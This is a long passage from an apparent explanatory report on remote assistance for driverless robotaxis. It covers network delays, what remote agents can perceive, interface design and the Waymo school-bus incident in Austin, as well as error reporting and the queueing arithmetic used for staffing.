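They compared the delays with targets from the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, which allows 100 ms for video to reach a remote driver and 20 ms for commands to return. With lightly compressed video from one camera, 29% of frames missed the target. Stronger compression cut that to about 0.5%. With three cameras, which an operator needs for turns and lane changes, between 4% and 13% of frames arrived late, depending on the streaming software. Commands were much faster, with a median delay of 17 ms, but more than a third missed the 20 ms target.

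Late frames also tend to come in clusters. When a moving car switches from one mast to another (a handover), frames take nearly twice as long to arrive on average. Several handovers in quick succession, which happened mostly on turns, delayed frames even more. In one stretch the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such spikes could last more than half a minute. In four seconds, a remotely driven car would travel 54 metres at 30 mph and 18 metres at 10 mph.

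Cars near the same mast also compete for capacity. When Fezeu and colleagues streamed lidar from two vehicles at once, each got about half the radio resources and the median delay more than doubled. This was a stress test, and compressed video would strain the network much less.

Compressing video saves time but removes detail. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hoffmann and others in which people reacted more slowly at the two heaviest compression levels. At a milder level, they noticed that the picture was worse, but their reactions were not measurably slower. How much detail an operator needs also depends on the scene. Neumeier asked people to rate clips of ten real drives at five quality levels, and to say whether they would trust each picture for remote driving. The ratings yielded no minimum acceptable quality for two scenes in which a car may well need help,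 a rainy suburban night and a rainy highway at dawn or dusk.

### Reducing the effect of delay

The most direct way to deal with a dead spot is to use two carriers. Fezeu and colleagues tried switching between T-Mobile and Verizon whenever one connection weakened. In the example they show, frame delay stayed under 100 ms except when capacity fell too suddenly for the software to react. Splitting each frame between both carriers works less well, because the whole frame waits for the slower one. Neither method helps where both networks are poor. Neumeier therefore also considers whitelisting, or allowing remote driving only on roads known to have good coverage.

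Software can also reduce the amount of video data the car sends. Neumeier tested a stream that keeps the lane and important objects sharp and blurs the rest, and viewers rated it good enough for remote driving. However, the software can blur something it has failed to recognise, which may be what the operator needs to see.

A predictive display changes what the operator sees without reducing the delay. Majstorović and colleagues describe one that draws the car and nearby road users where they should be now, instead of where the camera last recorded them. This works for a car holding its lane, but no display can predict the movements of a pedestrian who has only just decided to cross.

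Driving more slowly is simpler, and Neumeier proposes an algorithm that lowers the recommended speed as latency rises, taking account of curves, braking distance and the vehicle ahead. In a basic version of the braking calculation, stopping distance is *v*(*t* + *L*) + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed, *t* is the driver's reaction time, *L* is the round-trip latency and *a* is the braking rate. With a one-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 mph with no latency stops in about 28 metres. With half a second of latency, it must slow to about 26 mph to stop in the same distance.

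That modest reduction is enough only if the latency stays at half a second. For a four-second spike like the one in Minneapolis, the driver would need to have slowed the same car to about 12 mph before the spike began.

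## What a remote person can understand of a scene

An agent who answers a car's request has to make sense of a street they see only on a screen and were not watching a moment earlier. Psychologists call a person's grasp of a scene situational awareness. Mica Endsley developed the usual definition with military pilots and divided it into three levels. Perceiving is noticing what is there, such as a van stopped in the lane. Understanding is interpreting it, for example by working out that the van's driver is making a delivery. Projecting is predicting what will happen next, such as that the driver is likely to step back into the road.

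In Endsley's model, each level depends on the one below it, but people don't seem to think in such a strict order. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten drivers eight videos filmed from a moving car and asked them to describe what was happening and what might happen next. The drivers mixed understanding and prediction throughout their answers. The levels are still useful for classifying what a remote operator can get wrong.

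### What the video leaves out

When a driver moves, nearby objects shift against the background, which helps the driver judge distance. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) explains that a forward camera conveys less of this shift and that poor image quality removes other depth cues. An agent may therefore notice a gap but misjudge whether the car fits through it. Any sound the agent gets is of lower quality and competes with the noise of the operations centre.

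A remote operator also can't feel the car move. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) singles out the slope of the road and the car's speed as things a driver normally senses through the body. Losing these sensations matters a good deal to a remote driver, but much less to an agent advising a stopped car.

A narrow view affects both jobs. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* (Malone and Brünken, 2021) describes earlier simulator research in which drivers with three monitors adjusted their speed for potential hazards sooner than drivers with one. A remote operator also has to remember which way each camera points. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera left for a closer look, forgot to turn it back, and drove the robot into the crowd. A robotaxi's cameras are fixed, so its remote operator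 can't make that particular mistake.

Remote staff have some advantages over a driver. The car's sensors can detect things a person in the seat would miss, and cars in the fleet can share data about a closed road. Deciding how much of this information to show is difficult. Wolf and Diermeyer reviewed more than 60 interfaces and found 57 kinds of information that a screen might display.

More information can make a scene harder to understand. For the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested 94 people on 16 driving videos, adding a rear-view picture to some and sound to others. After each video, participants typed answers to three questions, such as why they were waiting behind the blue car, with one question for each level of awareness. They got about half right. The rear-view picture slightly lowered their scores, and sound made no measurable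 difference. Scores fell by more than 25% when Mutzenich counted only confident correct answers, which means many correct answers were partly guesswork.

None of the questions required the rear view or the sound, so the experiment could show whether the extra feeds distracted participants but little about how useful they are. The rear-view picture also covered a corner of the main one. The 50% figure is not an estimate of how often agents are wrong, because participants answered from memory after a video had ended, while an agent can keep looking at the live scene.

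### Joining a scene already under way

A driver who has followed a van for several streets may have seen it stop twice for deliveries. A remote agent who joins at the third stop sees only a stationary van and must work out whether it is parked or waiting for traffic. Rewinding the video may settle it, but watching the previous ten seconds at normal speed delays the agent by another ten. Mutzenich and colleagues suggest giving operators a short video summary of the moments before the request. Tener and Lanir put road signs from the previous stretch in their interface's status bar, along with warnings of trouble ahead, because operators usually start without context.

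Someone who has monitored the car for an hour knows what has happened but may have stopped paying attention. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes this problem among people in partly automated cars, who can come to rely on the system and disengage from driving. It cites the view that they can't realistically stay alert and quickly regain awareness of the road when the system alerts them. An agent who has just received a request is paying attention but knows nothing about the scene. Rest breaks help a tired monitor but don't give a newly connected agent the history from before the call. A very quiet shift could produce both problems at once, since Mutzenich and colleagues warn that too few requests may reduce an operator's vigilance.

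### How long it takes to grasp a scene

How quickly a remote person can understand a scene depends heavily on what they have to find out. In one experiment that Mutzenich and colleagues summarise, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the other cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. In another, people in a partly automated car needed 5 to 8 seconds to take back control after playing on a tablet. A remote driver would probably need longer, because these people were already sitting in the car.

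Remote agents also understand a scene faster when they know why the vehicle needs assistance. Without a stated cause, they have to diagnose the problem rather than answer a specific question, such as one about a row of cones. In field trials of semi-autonomous off-road vehicles, published in 2004, remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the request specified that a planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it gave no cause. The vehicles and displays are too old for these times to apply to robotaxis, but the difference is large.

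Another of Mutzenich's experiments is the closest to remote assistance. She filmed streets with a 360-degree camera on the roof of a stationary car and asked 52 people to imagine that a driverless car had stopped there. For each of 60 videos, they pressed a key to choose whether the car should continue, go left, go right or reverse. They did not have to drive, and they were told that the car would wait until the move was safe. Each person watched half the videos on a monitor, dragging with a mouse to look around, and half in a headset.

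The 47 people with usable results took an average of 5.8 seconds on the monitor and chose correctly about 92% of the time. In the headset, they averaged 4.7 seconds and about 96%. So ordinary drivers with a few practice videos can usually choose a sensible direction within seconds, without first working out the position and speed of everything in view.

However, the scenes were easier than those an agent may face. Four researchers reviewed the original 90 videos and discarded 22 because the correct answer was debatable. The discarded scenes may be the ones in which a car most needs a human. There was also little time pressure, because each video lasted 29 seconds and no traffic was building up behind a real car. The experiment therefore can't show how accurate agents are when they have to judge an ambiguous scene quickly.

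### Screens and headsets

The headset in Mutzenich's experiment halved the share of wrong choices. This may be because turning one's head is quicker than dragging a picture with a mouse, rather than because people felt more present in the street. If so, an operations centre that shows several camera views side by side might get much of the same benefit without headsets.

Earlier studies she reviews had conflicting results. In one, a headset made it easier to interpret a scene with a stopped car. In another, the type of display didn't significantly affect situational awareness, but sharper video improved people's decisions about whether the car could continue. In a third, people wearing a headset still had collisions in narrow spaces, but they were steering a real test vehicle remotely, which an agent doesn't do.

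Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a headset could replace a whole control station. They copied a station that the car-parts company Valeo uses for four vehicles, and built a virtual version with the same screens in the same places. Sixteen people watched for alerts on both. In the virtual version, they missed 7.6% more alerts when monitoring alone and reported a higher workload. With a newer headset and 24 participants, reaction times matched those on physical screens, and half the participants preferred the headset.

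In a separate study, rearranging the physical monitoring screens shortened reaction times by 11.6%. For a company whose agents sit at desks all day, this is probably a better first step than a headset, which can cause nausea and eye strain.

### The cost of switching between cars

Switching between vehicles takes time because the operator has to set aside one scene and rebuild their understanding of another. It takes longer when the tasks also differ. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes operators of ground vehicles patrolling a fence, who struggled to navigate and look for hazards at the same time. When they only watched the cameras, one person could cover five vehicles with a small loss of performance. The time to spot an obstacle rose from 4 to 5 seconds, and the share of obstacles missed rose from 3% to 4%.

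Kalamkar and colleagues measured how well people monitor other vehicles while driving one remotely. Participants had to call out when a map showed heavy traffic on a car's route, a battery ran low or a camera feed froze. When they were also driving a simulated car, they missed 27% more alerts on the physical station and took about a quarter longer to react. This is a warning for any company that might let a remote driver monitor other cars, but it applies much less to an agent who advises one car at a time and monitors nothing else.

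*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that job, although it made the job harder by presenting several requests together. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote control had two minutes to guide one to four simulated cars through roadworks. They could see two cars at once but control only one. On a 20-point scale, their average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, and they left more requests unresolved. With several requests open, they spent over a quarter of their viewing time on the panel for the car they weren't controlling.

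An agent who takes one request at a time avoids part of this problem but still has to work out each car's situation from scratch. A simulation that repeats the same roadworks can't measure well how hard that is. The simulation may also overstate other difficulties, because trained staff should know their tools better than participants in a single 80-minute session.

### How the interface shapes the answer

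The way a request is framed can influence an agent's answer. A yes-or-no question saves time by directing the agent's attention to one part of the scene, but the agent may then overlook the rest. An agent asked whether cones close the left lane may study the cones and miss a worker holding back traffic in the right lane. Agents sometimes answer such questions incorrectly, as one in Austin did about a school bus.

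Even an agent who notices the worker may have no button to report this. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a similar limitation in tests of situational awareness, where someone who is well aware of the weather can't show it unless they are asked about it. They were criticising research methods, but a screen that offers only "yes" and "no" has the same flaw. An option to report that the question doesn't cover the problem would help.

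A command menu can mislead the remote agent in the same way. Tener and Lanir's interface chooses which commands to show based on the software's diagnosis of why the car stopped. This is convenient when the diagnosis is right, but if the software has misclassified a queue of traffic as parked cars, the agent may see commands for overtaking parked cars.

When the car proposes a whole plan, the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Companies still have reasons to want cars to propose plans. In an experiment by Colley and colleagues, participants chose from paths that the software suggested, clicked points to make a path, or drew one with the mouse. Choosing a suggested path produced the lowest workload, 6.1 out of 20 compared with 9.7 for drawing, and kept the cars closer to the middle of their lanes. But a person can approve a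 suggested path without looking at the road along it, as they would have to do to draw one. The experiment did not measure whether participants would reject an unsafe suggestion.

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* gives evidence of over-reliance among people inside cars. Remote agents may be more sceptical, since a car contacts them only when it needs help, but if the proposed plan is almost always good, approving it could become a habit. Motional's second check of an approved plan is weaker protection in that case, because the software may misunderstand a traffic rule the same way twice. Agents might judge more independently if they saw the scene for a few seconds before the plan, though each answer would take longer.

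Measuring agents' speed, as Waymo does, can discourage that kind of care. In Mutzenich's monitor test, decisions to reverse took about 49% longer than decisions to continue, probably because people had to rule out every other direction first. A target for average handling time would put the most pressure on these slower decisions, and an agent could meet it by approving the obvious way forward. A fairer target would vary with the type of request and would not penalise unsure agents for taking longer or asking a colleague.

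## When remote staff give the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that there was no school bus nearby with its signals on. The car then drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash, but the car had followed the kind of advice that companies say their cars reject.

### The school bus in Austin

The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 a.m., on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended on the driver's side. The road has no central divider, so oncoming traffic also had to stop.

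An empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed on the Waymo's right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove on with the stop arms still out, and so did the car behind it, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

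It is odd that the car sent remote staff a question, since it had already stopped correctly. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) attributes the question to the passing traffic. That is plausible, because other drivers' behaviour can help show what is happening on the road, though here it was misleading. But the NTSB gives only the order of events, not the reason for the question.

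The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer either. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of high latency, but neither seems likely. The agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines. The stop arms were out before the question and still out after the answer, so even a picture several seconds old would have shown them. The agent may have answered too fast, or passing cars may have hidden part of the bus. The question also combined two facts, so we can't tell from the "No" which one the agent got wrong.

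As of early September 2026, the NTSB's page had not changed since 3 March and gave no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, but these will not be binding. Koopman points out that NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, has not responded satisfactorily to several of the NTSB's earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

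On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier repair worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) connects the query to the Michigan agent's answer, though it wrongly places the car behind the bus.

### What a car can refuse

Six of the seven companies say in some form in their letters that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office reports that all seven said so, but Tesla's letter does not include this, although Tesla's staff can do more to a car than any other company's. James Owens, who replied for Nuro, writes that its system overrides remote inputs that could create a safety risk, and Interiano says an Aurora truck would not accept an unsafe recommendation. McNamara, writing for Waymo, says in one place that the car refuses unsafe "path suggestions"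 and in another that it can refuse "any guidance it deems unsafe".

The narrower claim is believable. If an agent proposes a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it, the car has evidence independent of the agent that the path is bad. McNamara says Waymo tests this behaviour before every software release. The check can still fail if the sensors miss something.

In Austin, the car requested a fact from the remote agent because its own evidence was not good enough to establish it. That same evidence gave the car no basis for rejecting the agent's answer. Once it accepted the "No", its software no longer treated the vehicle ahead as a loading school bus, and so treated driving past it as safe and legal. The car can therefore refuse any guidance it assesses as unsafe, as McNamara says, but a wrong answer can still lead it to do something dangerous, because the answer affects that assessment.

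A check for obstacles would not have stopped the car either, because the lane ahead was presumably clear. Drivers have to stop for a loading bus because a child may step out from a place they can't see. Sensors can't see those places either, and a car that reacts faster than any human may still hit a child who steps out. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school when a nine-year-old ran out between two vehicles in a queue. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

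Waymo's earlier school bus violations had a different cause, but the fix depends on the same fact that the agent got wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. By 17 November, Waymo had changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. That rule applies only when the software registers that the signals are on, so it doesn't apply if a remote agent wrongly answers "No".

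According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents behind the November query happened after the repair. If some of them also began with a wrong answer from remote staff, a better rule about when to wait would not have prevented those incidents.

### How much weight an answer deserves

A car doesn't have to treat an agent's answer as certain. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are on at *p*, and agents answer this type of question wrongly a share *e* of the time, whichever the true answer is. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on anyway is

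*pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)).

With *p* at 80% and *e* at 5%, both invented for illustration, the result is about 17%. A driver who thought there was a one-in-six chance that children were boarding would not go. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 1%. But two agents looking at the same obstructed video are not really independent, so the chance would fall by less.

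A car that overrules its remote agents gets little out of asking them, and it would block the road in just the situations where the company employs people to get it moving. In Austin, however, a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus pulled away, while a wrong "No" sent it past boarding children. The car could accept a "Yes" from one agent and require further confirmation before acting on a "No". McNamara does not describe how Waymo's software weighs an answer against its own estimate, so the software may already do some of this for other questions.

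Not answering the car would also have worked, and a slower answer would have done less harm. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies, and this question would have gone away once the school bus retracted its stop arms and left.

Koopman (2026) returned to the case in a talk, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, remarking that the promise that the computer rejects bad advice apparently doesn't hold for school buses. His larger complaint is that a company leaves nobody answerable for a bad answer when it insists its agents have no safety role. A person who phones a friend for advice remains accountable for what they do with it, but a machine can't be accountable. He compares the company's position to blaming a surgical robot's software after a remote operator has given it a dangerous input. He would hold the agent and the employer accountable wherever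 a human driver would be, but only as far as they could have avoided the harm.

That last condition matters for the agent in Novi. With a few seconds of video and a yes-or-no question, the agent had less chance to avoid the mistake than a driver facing the bus or the company that designed the question.

Waymo generally defends its cars by saying they do better than people. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says he is confident that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the incidents involved a collision. Five other vehicles also passed the Austin bus, which makes this easier to believe. Koopman's rough estimate, however, is that Waymo's rate of school bus violations is perhaps ten times the human rate. Peña is talking about safety and Koopman about violations,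 so they could both be right. Neither comparison supports the claim about refusing advice. McNamara's letter presents Waymo's system as a way to eliminate human error on the road, but in Austin a human error reached the road through the remote link.

### Other wrong answers, and late ones

The closest parallel to Austin is a January 2024 case in San Francisco, where a Waymo car waiting at a red light began to move forward. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car without touching it, according to a copy of the *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which companies must file under a federal standing order. Waymo said a remote operator had given the car a wrong command, Brad Templeton wrote in Forbes in March 2024.

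A red light, like a stop arm, leaves the road ahead physically clear, so a check for obstacles might have found nothing wrong until the moped appeared. The evidence is thinner than for Austin, where the NTSB had video and published the wording of the question and the answer. For San Francisco, the sources are the company's own crash report and a journalist's account of what the company said about the human's role.

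Without such details, it is hard to tell an agent's error from the software's. Rivers reports that Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed incidents in which cars entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred its driverless cars from freeways earlier that month, after several entered a construction closure. When a car moves off in front of a police officer, its software may have misread the gesture, or the car may have requested help and received a wrong answer. A bystander cannot tell which happened, but retraining agents would only help in the second case.

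Wrong guidance is more dangerous when a remote operator is driving the car, as Tesla's operators may in rare cases. The 10 mph cap limits the damage, but an operator who misjudges a gap could still steer into a fence, and nothing in Steakley's letter shows that the software would intervene.

Late answers cause different problems from wrong ones. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, discusses cars that stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power cut. Smith argues that whether a car counts as a Level 4 system depends on what it does while it waits for a human. It qualifies if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but a car that simply pauses in a junction until somebody answers is much harder to fit into that category. By that standard, a slow agent may delay a robotaxi but should never make it unsafe.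 The Austin car meets the standard because it was waiting where the law required it to wait.

### After a collision

Remote help worked as intended in Santa Monica. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting the girl, who got up and walked to the kerb. A Waymo agent, also in Novi, called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the street, where it stayed until the police came. The agent had no part in the crash and could not have prevented it. The NTSB based its account of the collision on video from the school and the car, so the evidence is good, but its report does not give the agent's response time.

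McNamara describes cars that pull over by themselves after a collision, but this one stayed in the lane and moved to the kerb after an agent gave it directions. The NTSB does not explain the difference. Perhaps the software kept the car still because a child was nearby, or the agent acted before the software had found a place to pull over.

In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then automatically pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying put would probably have been better. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review the crash, reported in 2024 that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car did not need a human's permission to pull over. A person might have stopped it if the car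 had waited long enough for them to check the right camera.

Koopman counts the decision to let a car move after a collision among the safety roles of remote staff. This is a better use of a human than the question in Austin because the car is already stationary, a wrong move could kill someone, and the person can use information that the car's sensors may lack, such as a call from a bystander. But it has the same weakness, because the software may be unable to detect the mistake if the agent wrongly reports that nobody is under the car.

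### What companies do about mistakes

Most of the measures companies describe, such as Waymo's instant decertification, deal with the person who made the mistake. Tesla takes an operator off live work for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. Nicole DuPuis, who replied for May Mobility, said its managers turn a badly handled session into a training simulation, counsel the agent one to one, and dismiss agents whose problems persist.

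Retraining makes sense if the agent didn't know the rule. It helps less if the agent knew what a stop arm means but couldn't make it out on the screen, because the next agent will get the same question with the same view. Aurora's approach, as Interiano describes it, fits this case better because the company investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result.

Undetected mistakes can also affect later trips. Wempe writes that plans Motional's agents have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data", so that its cars need less help in future. This is sensible when the agents are right, but if one approves a bad plan and nobody notices, the company could train its software on the error. Its cars may then repeat the mistake without requesting help.

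### Why nobody outside the companies can count the errors

The federal reporting system is built around crashes, so a company does not have to report an illegal pass if no crash occurs. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. The San Francisco red-light incident is in the federal record because a moped rider fell. If the rider had braked in time, Waymo would probably not have had to report it.

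Regulators therefore learn about many violations from other people. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first school bus investigation, in October 2025. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. In its recall report, Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September and said it had found the case through its own monitoring.

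Austin's numbers are better than most because its school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Koopman says this is the main reason so many of the reports come from there, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. But a bus camera can't show whether a remote agent answered a question before the car passed. The NTSB has published such an exchange for only one of these cases, so the Austin count doesn't show how many violations involved human error.

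Markey asked the companies to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had caused or contributed to.

| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| Motional | None has occurred |
| Zoox | Its public crash reports would mention any such role |
| Nuro | No list; no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles |
| Aurora | No list; its specialists only give advice |
| May Mobility | Confidential; refers him to NHTSA's crash data |
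| Waymo | Confidential; says it doesn't redact its crash narratives |
| Tesla | Does not address the question; cites trade secrets in general |

Only Motional gave a plain denial, and Markey's office notes that the company's cars typically ran with a human supervisor aboard, so remote advice had little chance to go wrong. Zoox's crash reports would not include a case like the one in Austin, which involved no crash.

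Aurora and May Mobility also argue that advice is never really the cause, because their staff only advise and the vehicle makes every driving decision. That reasoning would keep the list short whatever happened. It would exclude even the agent's "No" in Austin, although the car stayed where it was until the answer arrived.

The companies have some data on wrong answers. Waymo scores its agents on correctness, and May Mobility searches a database for remote sessions that agents could have handled better. Either company could publish the share of answers that its reviewers judged wrong, by type of question, without describing individual incidents.

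## How many remote staff a fleet needs

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. This staffing ratio, the number of vehicles per remote operator, changes a good deal depending on which vehicles and operators one counts. None of the other six companies that answered Markey gave enough information to calculate it.

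### What the ratio counts

The 70 agents are only those on duty at one time, and Waymo did not disclose how many it employs in total, according to a correction to Hawkins's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (2026). As a rough estimate, keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week (70 × 168), or 294 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays, illness or training.

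The 3,000 cars are Waymo's whole fleet, including those charging, parked or in the workshop. Together, the cars were driving four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. Assuming a moving car averages 15 mph, about 1,600 were moving at a typical moment.

| Way of counting | Result for Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| All cars per agent on duty | 43 |
| Moving cars per agent on duty (at an assumed 15 mph) | 23 |
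| All cars per agent employed (on assumed 40-hour weeks) | 10 |
| Miles driven per hour of agent time | 340 |
| Rides per hour of agent time | 34 |

Someone could therefore truthfully describe the same operation as having 10 cars per person or 43. The last two rows are probably the most useful for comparing companies, because they don't depend on how many cars are sitting in a depot.

Waymo's figure of 70 also includes the Event Response Team, which handles crashes. If ten of the 70 were doing that work, the other 60 would have 50 cars each. Waymo does not say whether the count includes staff who only answer riders' calls, or whether agents on a break are "on duty". Under May Mobility's break rules, agents are at their desks for about 84% of the working day, so keeping 20 desks occupied takes about 24 people.

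Finally, 43 is an average across all cities and times of day. McNamara writes that Waymo plans its staffing from request counts by city and time of day, so the ratio on a busy Friday evening may be quite different from the ratio at 4 a.m. His letter gives the number of agents and the number of cars, but he lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the trade secrets he can't publish, so presumably he means the ratios for each city and time of day.

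Waymo's agents don't monitor cars between requests, so the ratio isn't the number of cars each person watches. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which makes the ratio easy to misread.

### Later figures and other companies

Waymo kept such numbers confidential until February, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*, and no newer count of its agents appears to be public. Its service covered six cities in February and has grown a lot since. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports 15 US cities in August, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with commercial driverless service on 1 September.

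Rivers reported that Waymo had 4,488 cars in late November 2026. If it still had 70 agents on duty, each would have 64 cars. Keeping the February ratio would take about 105 agents. McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change with them, which would put the number below 105. But expanding to new cities, where the software has driven less, could raise it.

Markey asked all seven companies for their policies on operator-to-vehicle ratios, and none stated a ratio. Steakley says Tesla has two centres, one in Austin and one in Palo Alto that serves as a backup for the Austin service, but gives no headcount. DuPuis says only that May Mobility employs "a relatively small number" of agents. A Tesla ratio would be hard to compare with Waymo's because Tesla's operators also talk to riders and may occasionally drive a car.

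Zoox gives no numbers either, but Nalevanko says it tracks in real time how much of its tacticians' time is in use. When they get too busy, Zoox can change the ratio of staff to vehicles during the day by bringing in more tacticians or making fewer robotaxis available. It can also move sessions to another centre.

Markey's office points out that no federal standard governs these operations. In 2024, Goodall found no jurisdiction that required one remote operator per vehicle (*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*).

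### The arithmetic of a queue

A company can work out how many agents it needs from how often its cars send help requests and how long each request occupies an agent. Multiplying requests per hour by handling time in hours gives the workload in erlangs. One erlang is enough work to keep one agent busy all the time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars are on the road, each sends one help request an hour, and each request takes an agent 60 seconds. The workload is 1,000 × 1/60, or 16.7 erlangs, so 17 agents could just about keep up if the requests arrived at even intervals. In practice, several requests may arrive within a few seconds, and then none for a while. Agents can't work ahead during the quiet periods, so a centre with no spare staff soon has a queue.

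Call centres estimate the size of this problem with the Erlang C formula. For *N* agents and a workload of *A* erlangs, the chance that a request has to wait is

*X* / (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

and *S* is the sum of *A*ᵏ / *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The mean wait is that chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by *N* − *A*, the number of spare agents. For the 1,000 cars, the formula gives these results:

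| Agents | Cars per agent | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59 | 98% | 91% | 163 seconds |
| 18 | 56 | 93% | 67% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 50 | 83% | 34% | 6 seconds |
| 22 | 45 | 76% | 15% | 2 seconds |
| 25 | 40 | 67% | 4% | 0.3 seconds |

With 20 agents, staff are idle for a sixth of their time. A manager who sent three of them home for this reason would raise the average wait to almost three minutes. Adding five agents instead would save less than six seconds per request.

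The mean includes the two-thirds of requests that don't wait at all. With 20 agents, a car that has to wait does so for 18 seconds on average, and about 6% of all requests wait longer than half a minute. A wait of that length matters little in a parking bay, but a car stopped in a traffic lane may hold up everyone behind it.

If the request rate doubled to 2,000 an hour, 20 agents could answer at most 1,200, so the queue would grow by 800 an hour. The formula would no longer apply, because it assumes that the workload is smaller than the number of agents. After an hour, a car joining the back of the queue would wait 40 minutes. Once the rate returned to normal, the agents could reduce the backlog by only 200 requests an hour, so clearing it would take another four hours.

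Real queues would probably be shorter, because Erlang C assumes every request stays in the queue until someone answers it. Waymo says most of its cars' requests resolve themselves before an agent answers. These requests still take agents' time if someone has already started reviewing the scene.

Handling time affects the workload as much as the request rate does. If a better display cut handling time from 60 seconds to 50, the workload would fall by a sixth, just as it would if the cars sent a sixth fewer requests. Handling time has to include the seconds an agent needs to understand the scene as well as the time to click an answer.

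### Why large shared pools work better

If the company divided its 1,000 cars evenly among ten cities and dedicated two of its 20 agents to each, there would still be 50 cars per agent. But the chance that a car has to wait for an agent would rise from 34% to 76%, and the mean wait from 6 seconds to 136, because cars could be waiting in one city while agents were idle in another.

Larger pools also need proportionally fewer spare agents. Random peaks and lulls partly cancel out, so the number of spare agents only needs to grow roughly with the square root of the workload. With 10,000 cars, the workload is 167 erlangs, and about 177 agents would give the same one-in-three chance of waiting. Ten times as many cars would need about nine times as many agents, and the average wait would fall to about two seconds. A growing fleet can therefore have more cars per agent even if its software doesn't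 improve.

Waymo gets much of this benefit by returning each agent to a general pool after every request, and by reassigning work between its centres if one has an outage. Its certification rules reduce the benefit, because a car may have to wait if the only idle agents are not certified for its request. Training more agents for every task would help, but Waymo keeps the most complex work for senior staff in the United States.

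### When requests arrive together

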